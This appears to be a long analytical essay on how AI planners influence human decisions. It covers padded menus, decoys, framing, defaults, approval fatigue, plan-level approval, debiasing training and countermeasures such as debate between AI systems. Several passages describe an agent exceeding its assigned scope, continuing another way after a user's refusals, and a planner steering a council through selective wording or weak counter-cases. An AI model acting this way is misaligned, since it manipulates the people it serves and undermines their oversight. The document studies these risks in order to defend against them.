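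In the earlier budget example, one good alternative took away the planner's power to double the council's spending. Further alternatives usually add less. Suppose the value of a defence to the town has a standard deviation of $10 million, and the council can recognise the best one it sees. On average, a second option then raises the value of the best by $5.6 million, a third by $2.8 million and a fourth by $1.8 million. The next six together add only $5.1 million.

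This arithmetic assumes that the options are independent. Three barriers in slightly different places are worth little more than one, while relocation might be worth including even as a tenth option because it differs so much from the rest. The calculation also leaves out the planner's skill. If the planner already ranks the defences as the council would, the council needs only the first. The alternatives are valuable mainly because the planner may have misunderstood what the council wants.

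A long list gives the planner less control over which options appear, but the planner may regain some control by choosing their order. If a councillor stops reading after six of forty options, the planner has in effect chosen which six the councillor considers.

The amount of information in an answer also depends on the question. A yes or no gives the planner at most one bit, and a choice among four options at most two. Predictable answers give less. Anthropic's auto mode report gives rejection rates of 39% for plans and 3% for single actions. By the entropy formula used for the disease problem, an answer about a plan carries about 0.96 bits and an answer about a single action about 0.19. A planner therefore learns roughly five times as much from an answer about a plan, although some of that information will concern the wording rather than the user's values.

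### Padded menus and decoys

A menu can list several options and still offer little choice. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, described a familiar bureaucratic trick in his memoir *White House Years* (1979). Officials give the president several options, only one of which is realistic, and put that one in the middle. His joking example was a choice of nuclear war, the present policy or surrender.

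A planner could do the same by placing its barrier between a $1 million sandbag scheme and a $400 million dome over the whole town. In the budget model, the two extra options give the council almost no more protection. The sandbags miss its $50 million ideal by $49 million, so it would still accept a barrier costing up to $99 million, compared with $100 million when the barrier was the only option. Yet the council may feel that it has compared the alternatives carefully.

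A planner can pad a menu without intending to mislead. If a developer instructs it to always give three options and it has found only one good plan, it must invent the other two. Presenting one plan and explaining why the alternatives failed would be more honest.

A decoy is an extra option that few people choose but that makes another option look better. Huber, Payne and Puto showed the effect in 1982 by adding a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. A larger share of people then chose the original that was clearly better than the decoy. This breaks a basic rule of standard choice theory, that adding an option can't increase the share of people who choose an existing one.

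In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely describes offering 100 students a web subscription to *The Economist* for $59, a print subscription for $125, or both for $125. Nobody took print alone, 16 took the web subscription and 84 took both. When he offered another 100 students the same choice without the print-only option, 68 took the web subscription and 32 took both.

Few decoy effects are that large, and many attempts to produce them fail. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that decoys worked mostly when researchers described the options in numbers, and rarely when people saw pictures or tried the products. But a planner usually compares its options in a table of numbers. To promote a $90 million barrier that protects 9,000 households, it could add another that costs $95 million and protects 8,500. Every figure might be accurate, and the second barrier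 might be a real proposal from a contractor.

The simplest defence is to remove any option that is worse than another in every respect, or to move it to an appendix. Padding is harder to detect because an absurd option can still be better than the others in some respect, just as the sandbags are the cheapest option.

A company whose planner serves many users can check its menus for padding by looking at which options users choose. If the three positions on its menus attract 40%, 35% and 25% of choices, the entropy is about 1.56 bits, and raising 2 to that power gives 2.9 effective options. If the shares are 95%, 3% and 2%, there are about 1.3. An auditor can use a low number to decide which menus to read, though it doesn't prove padding, because one option may be much better than the others.

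### Letting a rule set the number

When a question has a right answer, a planner can use a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide how many options to show. It produces a prediction set, a list just long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose a town's sea wall leaks, and an AI system estimates how likely each possible cause is. Engineers have confirmed the causes of 99 past leaks. For each, they look up the probability the system gave the true cause, then sort the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 20%, the system will list every cause it gives at least 20%. As long as the new leak resembles the old ones, the list will contain the true cause at least 90% of the time.

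The length of the list then depends on the system's confidence. If it assigns 85% probability to a blocked drain, it lists only that. If it assigns about 30% to each of three causes, it lists all three, and the engineer can see that the case is uncertain. But the 90% is an average over all leaks, so for a rare kind of leak the list could include the true cause much less often.

People seem to make better decisions with such lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which people who saw sets of varying length were more accurate than people who saw fixed-length sets with the same guarantee.

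In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) studied 2,751 people classifying images. They required some participants to choose from the system's prediction set and let others overrule it. Those who had to choose from the set performed better. People who were free to overrule a good system evidently did so too often at the wrong times.

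The approach also works for a series of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri and colleagues had 1,600 people play a game about containing wildfires. At each turn, an AI agent reduced the available actions and the player chose from those left. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and slightly better than the AI agent alone.

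All of these results depend on knowing which choices were good. The images had correct labels and choices in the wildfire game were scored, so the researchers could measure how often the set contained a good choice and adjust its length. For flood defences, nobody can look up 99 past towns and find the correct balance between protecting many households and protecting the most exposed.

If a developer used past approvals in place of a known right answer, they could build sets that contain the option a council would approve in 90% of cases. But earlier planners' wording influenced those approvals, so the sets would carry over that influence and present it as what councils want. Requiring the council to choose from the set would be worse. That restriction prevents mistakes when there is a known right answer, but here it would only let the planner decide which options the council can choose.

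A planner can still let the number of options depend on uncertainty, as long as the uncertainty concerns the council's values. It could include every option that would be best under some value the council might reasonably hold. Take four defences:

| Defence | Cost | Households protected | Best if protecting a household is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watertight houses | $30 million | 5,000 | Less than $12,000 |
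| Sea wall | $60 million | 7,500 | $12,000 to $20,000 |
| Harbour barrier | $90 million | 9,000 | More than $20,000 |
| Relocation | $80 million | 7,000 | Never |

The sea wall costs $30 million more than watertight houses and protects 2,500 more households, which is $12,000 for each extra household. The same calculation for the barrier gives the other boundary. A council that values protecting a household at somewhere between $10,000 and $30,000 should see three options, but one that is sure the value exceeds $20,000 needs to see only the barrier.

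Relocation never qualifies, because the sea wall costs less and protects more households. It might qualify if the table included how many people remain in danger when a defence fails. The rule can therefore exclude an option as effectively as a biased planner can, so the council should check which measures the table includes before trusting the list.

### Approval fatigue

The number of options matters less if users don't read them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 AI agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions as the agent works. A request such as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and they argue that users turn into "OK-button machines".

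In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee got used to similar requests and "stopped caring". These are self-reports from volunteers, and people probably understate their own carelessness.

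Usage data show that people give up step-by-step approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving every action to watching for trouble.

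That is plausible, but the records fit other explanations too. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start than those who quit. An agent that works without approvals also gives its user more to interrupt. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, which could mean that they were watching and saw nothing wrong, or that they weren't watching.

Approval prompts can fail even before people get tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually allowed 40% of these extra actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

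Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Among these participants, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. But about a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

Asking less often didn't make people stricter. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had approved the harmless actions, and it allowed 46% of the extra actions. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. The result still suggests that people put off decisions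 when they write rules, then approve most of the actions when asked.

Salerno and colleagues warn against systems that learn a user's preferences from repeated approvals, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than what the user wants.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

One solution is to ask the user to approve the whole plan before work begins. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that the company introduced Plan Mode in Claude Code partly because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. The higher rejection rate for plans fits that reasoning, although users may also reject a plan because they want to refine it.

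Seeing the whole plan also prevents errors that can't be spotted in any single step. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, for example, most people chose the worse combination.

With a flood defence, the council has another reason to decide early. Suppose it approves a survey, then dredging, then foundations, each in a separate vote. By the third vote, refusing would leave the town with a churned-up harbour and no protection. As in the budget example, the planner has more power when refusing leads to a worse result, so its power grows with each step the council approves.

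Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the work will follow it. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Salerno and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the end result, because an early error can spoil all the work that depends on it.

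A refusal can also be ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish rejecting an action from ruling out an approach. If the council refuses to demolish a pier, the planner needs to be told whether the council objects to the contractor's method or wants the pier kept.

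A simple model shows how often to check work already under way. Suppose an agent goes wrong once in every 100 minutes on average, and a check takes two minutes of the user's time. If the user checks every T minutes, each mistake wastes about T/2 minutes of work before the user catches it. The total time lost per minute of work is 2/T + T/200 minutes, which is lowest when T is 20. Cutting mistakes to a quarter would only halve the number of checks, to one every 40 minutes.

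If a minute of the user's time were worth nine minutes of the agent's, the original agent would need a check only once an hour. The model assumes that users catch every mistake when they check and can undo it. If tired users catch fewer, some of the checks are wasted. If a mistake can't be undone, periodic checks aren't enough, and the agent has to ask before it acts.

The planner also influences the outcome by choosing which questions to ask. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped work in 500,000 turns, and the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are useful, but the user never sees the ones the planner decided not to ask. A flood planner could ask the council many questions about the colour of the railings and decide the height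 of the barrier itself. The council should therefore list in advance the decisions that must come back to it.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because doing so adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells a product that this requirement would slow down. In Yan's experiment, requiring approval of every action blocked 60% of the extra actions, more than either alternative, so the friction did provide some protection.

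### A rule of thumb

For a decision that depends on the decider's values, a planner should usually offer two to four realistic options, including waiting where possible. It should say which one it recommends and name the serious alternatives it dropped. It should then ask for approval of the whole plan once, and again only if the plan changes, the next action would be hard to undo, or the work goes beyond what the decider agreed to. It can log everything else.

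Several situations call for something different:

- **A known right answer:** the planner should let a prediction set determine the number, provided it has enough confirmed past cases.
- **An expert decider:** someone with firm preferences can handle a long list, preferably one they can sort and filter themselves.
- **An emergency:** with a storm due tomorrow, one good plan and a quick yes or no may be best, and the council can review the choice afterwards.
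- **Routine work that is easy to undo:** the planner can often proceed without asking and let the user reverse the result.
- **A new planner or an unfamiliar task:** frequent checks make sense until the decider knows what kinds of mistake to expect.

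## Can people be trained to resist framing?

A town could try to make its councillors harder to sway instead of changing how the planner writes, but the evidence for this is discouraging. Framing affects experts about as much as anyone else, and the best-tested training programmes reduce biases other than framing. Warning people about a default leaves much of its effect in place.

### Does expertise protect?

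Doctors were among the first experts tested. In the lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues, switching between survival and mortality figures shifted experienced physicians' choices as much as those of patients and students. However, the physicians were imagining themselves as the patient, so the study doesn't show what they would advise.

Professional philosophers are a harder test, because their job includes examining whether two descriptions are equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone considered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown. Each person read one problem in terms of lives saved and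 the other in terms of deaths.

Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem they saw described deaths, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The wording shifted choices by 47 percentage points for philosophers and 40 for the other academics, and chance could explain that 7-point difference.

Half the participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were asked to weigh arguments on both sides and consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". They typically spent 77 seconds on the first problem, compared with 45 for the other participants, but the framing effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who already knew about framing effects or the 13% who claimed expertise in them. Only about 65 people claimed expertise, so the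 study could have missed a modest benefit. A longer pause might also have helped, since Kühberger's review suggests that deliberation reduces framing effects somewhat.

Question order influenced specialists too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about killing one person to save five from a runaway boxcar, either by diverting the boxcar or by putting someone in its path. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both acts the same moral rating when they judged the diversion first, compared with 56% when they judged it second.

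Intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students in one experiment, and were more confident in their decisions. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave both groups, along with adults who had left college, 30 risky choices worded as gains and as losses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*, the 36 agents came from one unnamed federal agency, and the other adults' results fell between those of the agents and the students.

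There were few agents, and they also differed from the students in age and career, so this is weak evidence that experience makes people more susceptible to framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite Kühberger's 1998 pooled analysis, which found no significant difference in framing effects between types of participant. It is safer to conclude that expertise doesn't protect people from framing than that it makes them more susceptible.

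Reyna thinks the agents' result reflects experience, which teaches people to rely more on the gist of an option, its simple meaning, and less on its exact numbers. In the first version of the disease problem, the gist is a choice between certainly saving some people and perhaps saving nobody, which favours the sure programme. In the second, it is a choice between some people certainly dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favours the gamble. In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* (2018), Reyna argues that relying on gist generally goes with healthier outcomes, even though it produces these inconsistencies. Even if that is true of everyday risks, a planner could still influence a council by choosing which gist to suggest.

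Knowledge of the subject may protect people from framing better than general reasoning skill does, as it did for the basketball experts in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, a review of training for the public, similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject showed less anchoring, and that giving people relevant information reduced anchoring in one study. The philosophers had no such advantage because the disease they were asked about was invented. But framing still affected the physicians, who did know something about surgery.

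### Training by game and video

The best evidence that training can reduce bias comes from two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In one game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes judgments along the way. After each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their answers were and gives them practice problems.

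The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, and believing that one is less biased than one's peers. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, and assuming that others think as one does. Neither included framing. In the first experiment, the games reduced bias scores by 46% immediately and 35% after two months. In the second, they reduced scores by 32% immediately and 24% after three months. The videos reduced scores by 19% and 26% at first and by about 20% later.

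The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but they also improved on three forms it hadn't covered, and that improvement was still there two months later. However, Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group and compared people with their own earlier scores, so practice at taking the tests could account for part of the gain. About a fifth of participants didn't complete the follow-up.

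Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the benefit of training carries over outside the laboratory. They offered the game to business students in Paris, who also solved a case in class without knowing the two were connected. In the case, a racing team must decide whether to compete on a cold day. The evidence shows that its engine will almost certainly fail, but students can see this only by comparing a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without them.

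Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the mistake of racing, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The trained students were about 19% less likely to make the mistake, the figure given in the journal's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, although another copy gives 29%. The students had picked their own training dates, so they weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Reassuringly, the gap was larger among students who trained within three days before or after the case, who were presumably more alike. Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier chose to race 63.2% of the time, 9 points below the untrained group, but there were only 57 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. This was a single field experiment and needs repeating in other settings, according to PsyPost.

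This training could help a council whose planner argues for only one option. A councillor who has learned to look for contrary evidence might ask which storms the barrier failed to survive. But the training doesn't directly help with the difference between "protects 9,000" and "leaves 1,000 exposed", because neither phrase leaves out evidence if the reader knows the total. It is unknown whether the training would reduce framing effects indirectly.

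### Numbers, money, reasons and a second language

Skill with numbers seems to help with attribute framing. A numerate councillor can work out the figure the planner left out, while a less numerate one may rely on the figure given. The benefit doesn't clearly extend to choices between a sure thing and a gamble. The studies compare people who already differ in skill, so they can't show whether an arithmetic course would reduce framing effects, or for how long.

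Incentives work when people know how to do better but aren't trying. With framing, people often don't know how, and the effect persists even when payoffs are large. Morewedge and colleagues warn that when people don't know how they are biased, or by how much, stronger incentives can make bias worse, because people put more effort into the wrong correction. Any benefit may also disappear once the payments stop.

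Asking people for reasons might make them think beyond the wording. The waiting period for philosophers was a weak version of this, since they were asked for arguments on both sides but didn't have to write them down. Requiring written reasons would be stronger, but a council that had to explain its vote might simply repeat the planner's arguments, as most analysts in the Anthropic trial did, and feel more certain afterwards.

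The evidence for **choosing in a foreign language**, unlike that for the training games, concerns framing itself. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) reported that the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when people read it in a foreign language they had learned. One explanation is that words in a second language carry less emotion. The protection presumably lasts only while someone is working in that language. Few councils could use this method, and a councillor who misunderstood the maintenance costs in a second language would be worse off.

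### Telling people about the default

A warning takes less effort than any of these. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested one in *Warning*, using an advance directive, a form that states which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The choices were hypothetical. The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027. They were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, aged about 50 on average.

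Each form came with answers already ticked, which favoured prolonging life for some participants and comfort at the end of life for others. Some participants learned about the ticked answers before they filled in the form, and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows the share who chose comfort, averaged across five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes.

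| When people chose | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 |
| Again on a blank form, after learning about the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 |

The warning reduced the effect by roughly two-fifths, which helped but left most of the effect in place. On the form's general question about the goal of care, over three-quarters chose comfort whichever box was already ticked. Most people already had a firm view on that question and didn't need protecting.

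The warning also told participants that other people had been given the opposite default, so they had no reason to treat theirs as advice, whereas a planner's default usually is advice. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that the default would have kept more of its effect if the warning had said that policymakers chose it because they thought it best. A council that reads "we have set the barrier as the default because we recommend it" may take this as a reason to accept the barrier.

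The American Marketing Association describes other experiments in which defaults still worked after disclosure, including one that offered people hot chocolate with or without whipped cream. A meta-analysis co-written by Paunov found no difference in effectiveness between disclosed and undisclosed nudges across 19 studies. Only two of those studies took place in the field, and most concerned defaults, so there is much less evidence about disclosing a choice of wording. The philosophers who knew about framing effects were in a similar position, though, and their knowledge did not help them.

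People may be entitled to know about a default whether or not knowing changes their choice, so none of this is a reason to keep it secret. But a planner's developer can't claim to have dealt with the default's influence by adding a notice.

### Why awareness is not enough

To correct for an influence, people must notice it and know which way and how far it pushed them. A warning usually helps only with noticing it. Of the 100 councils from earlier, 70 approve the barrier under the favourable description and 50 under the other. If we assume that the wording never pushes a council in the opposite direction, 50 of the 70 would have approved under either description, and the other 20 should reconsider. Even if all 70 learn that the wording favoured the barrier, no council can tell which group it belongs to. If each concludes that it would have approved anyway, 50 of them (71%) will be right,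 and the 20 mistaken approvals will stand. If all 70 reverse their votes, 50 of them will be wrong.

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which was one of the biases the games targeted. The analysts in the farm trial were poor judges of how much the agent influenced them, and Reyna's intelligence agents showed larger framing effects and were more confident.

A frame or default may already have changed how people think by the time they try to correct for it. Loewenstein and colleagues found that the default on the first form still affected answers on the second, where keeping the old answer no longer saved any effort. They suggest that the default may have led people to think about the choice in a way that made the default seem sensible. A councillor who has spent ten minutes thinking about protected households will still have those thoughts after learning that the planner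 could have written about exposed ones.

In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, the training that improved people's ability to recognise biases the most was less effective at reducing them. People who watched the video improved from 35 to 69 points out of 100 on a test of recognising biases, while those who played the game improved from 36 to 59. But the game reduced bias more than twice as much as the video. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that personal feedback and practice made the difference, but they couldn't confirm this with their design.

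### Officials who approve plans for a living

Suppose the town gives the job to a full-time officer who reviews AI plans every day. She will learn the format, spot missing permits and work faster than any councillor, but it's much less clear that she will become less swayed by how a plan is framed. Morewedge and colleagues note that experts become accurate where they get clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, and often don't in fields such as parole decisions. It may take decades to find out whether approving a flood barrier was right. The officer also never learns what she would have decided if the plan had been described differently, so years of experience could make her more confident without making her less susceptible to framing.

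Her training should therefore focus on what flood defences usually cost and how well they usually perform, since a reader who knows what is typical needs to infer less from the planner's wording. The training game might also help her, mainly against one-sided arguments. A short course on framing effects probably wouldn't help much, judging by the evidence on philosophers.

The software could also give her feedback that ordinary work doesn't, by running the randomised wording test on her own approvals, with her knowledge, and reporting the result. It could do this for routine plans that are easy to undo. Detecting a 20-point effect would take about 180 plans, or nine weeks at 20 plans a week. She would then know which way the wording sways her and roughly how much, at least for plans of that kind. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also recommend looking at feedback-based training, but whether it would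 make her less susceptible is untested here.

A good trial could change the conclusion about training. Researchers would randomly assign working officials to receive either feedback on how framing affects their own decisions or no training, then measure the effect weeks later, on unfamiliar kinds of plan and with no reminder of the course. If training halved a presentation effect of 20 points, reliably detecting the change would take about 3,000 decisions, such as 30 from each of 100 officials, and more if officials differed widely in susceptibility. A lasting reduction of that size would justify training everyone who approves AI plans for a living. If the effect shrank only on plans like the practice ones, officials would need new training whenever the planner took on a new kind of work.

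## Which procedures reduce the influence of presentation?

Training seems to do little to reduce framing effects, so a town may do better to change how its councillors receive the plan. Seven procedures could help, but only one, a debate between two AI systems, has been tested directly with AI systems and human judges, and those tests used factual claims with right answers. Support for the other six comes from experiments with human-written choices, related tests of AI agents, or argument alone.

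| Procedure | What it counters | Status with AI planners |
|---|---|---|
| Show both frames of each figure | One-sided wording | Plausible; tests used human-written text |
| Compare options on the same measures | A flattering choice of scale | Plausible; tests used human-written text |
| Write down criteria before seeing the plan | Reasons that come only from the planner | Plausible; no random assignment in the Anthropic trial |
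| Give the strongest case for each option | One-sided argument | Proposed |
| Get a second system's summary | Omissions and habits of one system | Related tests on AI agents, not on deciders |
| Have two systems debate | One-sided argument and false claims | Tested on factual claims |
| Vary the wording across the council | Unnoticed dependence on wording | Plausible; common in surveys and experiments |

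### Both frames

A planner could write that the barrier "protects 9,000 of 10,000 households and leaves 1,000 exposed", so that neither number alone sets the reader's reference point. Druckman's version of the disease problem also stated both outcomes, and the framing effect disappeared.

Showing both frames does not necessarily produce a result halfway between the two. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who read only mortality figures were less inclined to choose surgery than people who read survival figures or both. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a randomised study with the same pattern, in which people who read a negative description found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than did people who read a positive or mixed one.

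Perhaps only people who see the mortality figures alone are misled, and everyone else judges the treatment about right. Or perhaps the favourable number influences people more even when they see both. These comparisons can't show which explanation is correct. If the second is, a planner that favours the barrier would lose very little persuasive advantage by mentioning the 1,000 exposed households.

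The page also gets longer, and both frames still use whichever measure the planner chose.

### One set of measures

Joint evaluation means judging the options together, on the same measures, instead of one at a time. It helped in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, where most people chose the worse combination until the researchers added the pairs up for them.

It also stops a planner from choosing the most flattering scale for each option. *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making* describes a study in which patients chose between two equally effective drugs. Of these patients, 57% chose the drug whose benefit was described in relative terms, and 15% chose the one whose benefit was described in absolute terms.

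Suppose the barrier and the sea wall would each cut the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 1%. The planner could truthfully write that the barrier halves the risk and that the sea wall lowers it by one percentage point. It could also write that either defence lowers the chance of at least one flood in 50 years from 64% to 39%. A table with one column for flood risk forces the planner to use the same scale for both.

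The council has to choose the columns, and an engineer has to check the figures the planner puts in them, which come to 20 for four options and five measures. The planner should also keep decoys out of the table. Some of what matters to people, such as leaving a street where their family has lived for generations, can't be shown in a column.

### Criteria before the plan

According to Mediafax, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest asking specialists for their opinion before the agent makes a recommendation. But in their trial, analysts who had already stated a view switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option.

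One explanation is that the analysts treated the agent's argument as better evidence than it was. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that yield per hectare is the right measure, and the agent gives her a sound argument for yield per operating cost. If she thinks such an argument is twice as likely to turn up when operating cost is the better measure, then by Bayes's rule her confidence in yield per hectare falls to 43%, and she changes her mind. But a coin flip had decided which measure the agent argued for, so the agent would have argued for operating cost even if yield per hectare was better. The argument may have taught her something, but she didn't see the equally good argument that probably existed for yield per hectare.

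The analysts had also stated a preference, which is hard to use as a check on someone else's reasoning. The agent's lean moved them much less on the final recommendation, where the client's threshold gave them a firmer standard, than on the analytical decisions. The two kinds of decision differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that a threshold such as "we want at least 7,500 households protected" will hold up better against an agent's lean than a preference such as "we like the sea wall".

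A threshold doesn't help much if the planner decides how to calculate the number, so the council would need to specify which storm the 7,500 households must be safe from and over how many years to count the costs.

The council should announce its measures and its standard of evidence, because doing so can make the planner run stricter tests. The council should keep its ideal budget and the councillors' provisional views private, because a planner could exploit the budget and slant its analysis towards those views.

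Writing a provisional view takes each councillor perhaps 15 minutes. Councillors risk committing themselves before they know enough. Someone who has never heard of maintenance costs, for example, won't list them as a criterion. The council should be free to change its criteria later, as long as it records each change and the reason, so that it can see whether the planner prompted the change.

### The strongest case for each option

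Mediafax lists a second proposal from the trial, that the agent should present arguments for both options. This addresses the analyst's problem, because she would also hear the case for yield per hectare. Turner thinks a user can get much of this from a carefully written AGENTS.md file, which gives a coding agent standing instructions. The file would tell the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Neither Turner nor the trial tested the idea.

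A planner that writes the cases for both options can still influence the choice. In the earlier model of searching over wordings, picking the best of 10 descriptions raised approval from 50% to about 58%. If the planner also writes 10 honest cases for relocation and shows the council only the weakest, and the two effects add up, the barrier would be chosen about 65% of the time. The council may still feel better informed than it did with one argument, because it sees two of equal length.

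A planner that usually measures outcomes by households protected will, without intending to, write a more persuasive case for the barrier than for relocation. It's better for someone who wants relocation to write that case, or at least approve it. In a town, one of the 1,000 exposed households could probably provide a volunteer, but a programmer choosing alone between two database designs would have to rely on another AI system.

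### A second system's summary

A second system can summarize the options without seeing the first summary. Where the two summaries differ, the council learns that the presentation involved a choice, which it could not have learned from either summary alone.

The second system should work from the drawings, surveys and cost data, because written reports leave a lot out. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) compared the reports of 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones with the code behind them. The AI reports mentioned about 64% of the analytical decisions, and the human reports about 53%. A system that read only the planner's report could not question the decisions missing from it.

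It would also pick up the planner's slant. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested leading models on a task adapted from research on human decisions. The models reacted to minor cues much more strongly than people did, as Dolan (2026) explains in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. Among Gao and Xiao's agents, imitating highly rated reports cut the spread of results by 80% to 99% where their measures converged, so close agreement between systems is not evidence that they are right.

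Even without access to the first summary, a second system may repeat its slant if it runs on the same model. Suppose a model leaves relocation off its list in 60% of runs. If the omissions are independent, two runs will both leave it out 36% of the time. If the omission comes from the model's training, the second run will leave it out whenever the first does, and the figure stays at 60%. The agent in the Anthropic trial looked much more like the second case, since it nearly always picked the same options when it wasn't assigned a side.

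Using a different developer's model helps with only some choices. In Gao and Xiao's study, Claude and Codex agents often measured trading volume differently. But *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding models, including versions of Claude and GPT, on choices between ways of writing code that work equally well. With no earlier code to follow, all four made the same choice on each of six questions in nearly every run. Two planners from different developers could similarly agree on the barrier because they learned from much the same text.

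The summary itself takes minutes. Somebody then has to compare the two versions, which for a flood plan might take an hour or two.

### Debate between two systems

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Each debater has a reason to point out what the other left out or got wrong, so the judge doesn't have to find it alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. People chose a statement before and after reading the debate.

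Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single system argued for one answer, as a planner with a recommendation does. Accuracy in that condition fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because many participants began with a false belief, which put their initial accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had merely confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by about 9 points.

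In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, which suggests that it did not confuse them. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% overall, and from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who had started with mainstream views.

However, Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat a judge answering alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A recent study they cite found that debate helps only when the debaters are better at answering the question than the judge. This suggests that debate would help a town council, which knows much less than its planner about tidal barriers, more than it would help the council's engineer.

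People should do the judging themselves. When AI models judged, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Debate also has a choice architecture. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because of evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also swapped the order of the arguments to cancel any advantage of position. They cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes. When both debaters run on the same model, they are also likely to miss the same arguments.

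The greatest limitation for a flood plan is that these accuracy results concern questions that have correct answers. A debate could help the council decide whether the barrier will last 50 years. It can also set out the reasons for protecting many households or the most exposed ones, but nobody can score the council's choice between those as right or wrong. A debate of this length is at least quick to read, at about three minutes.

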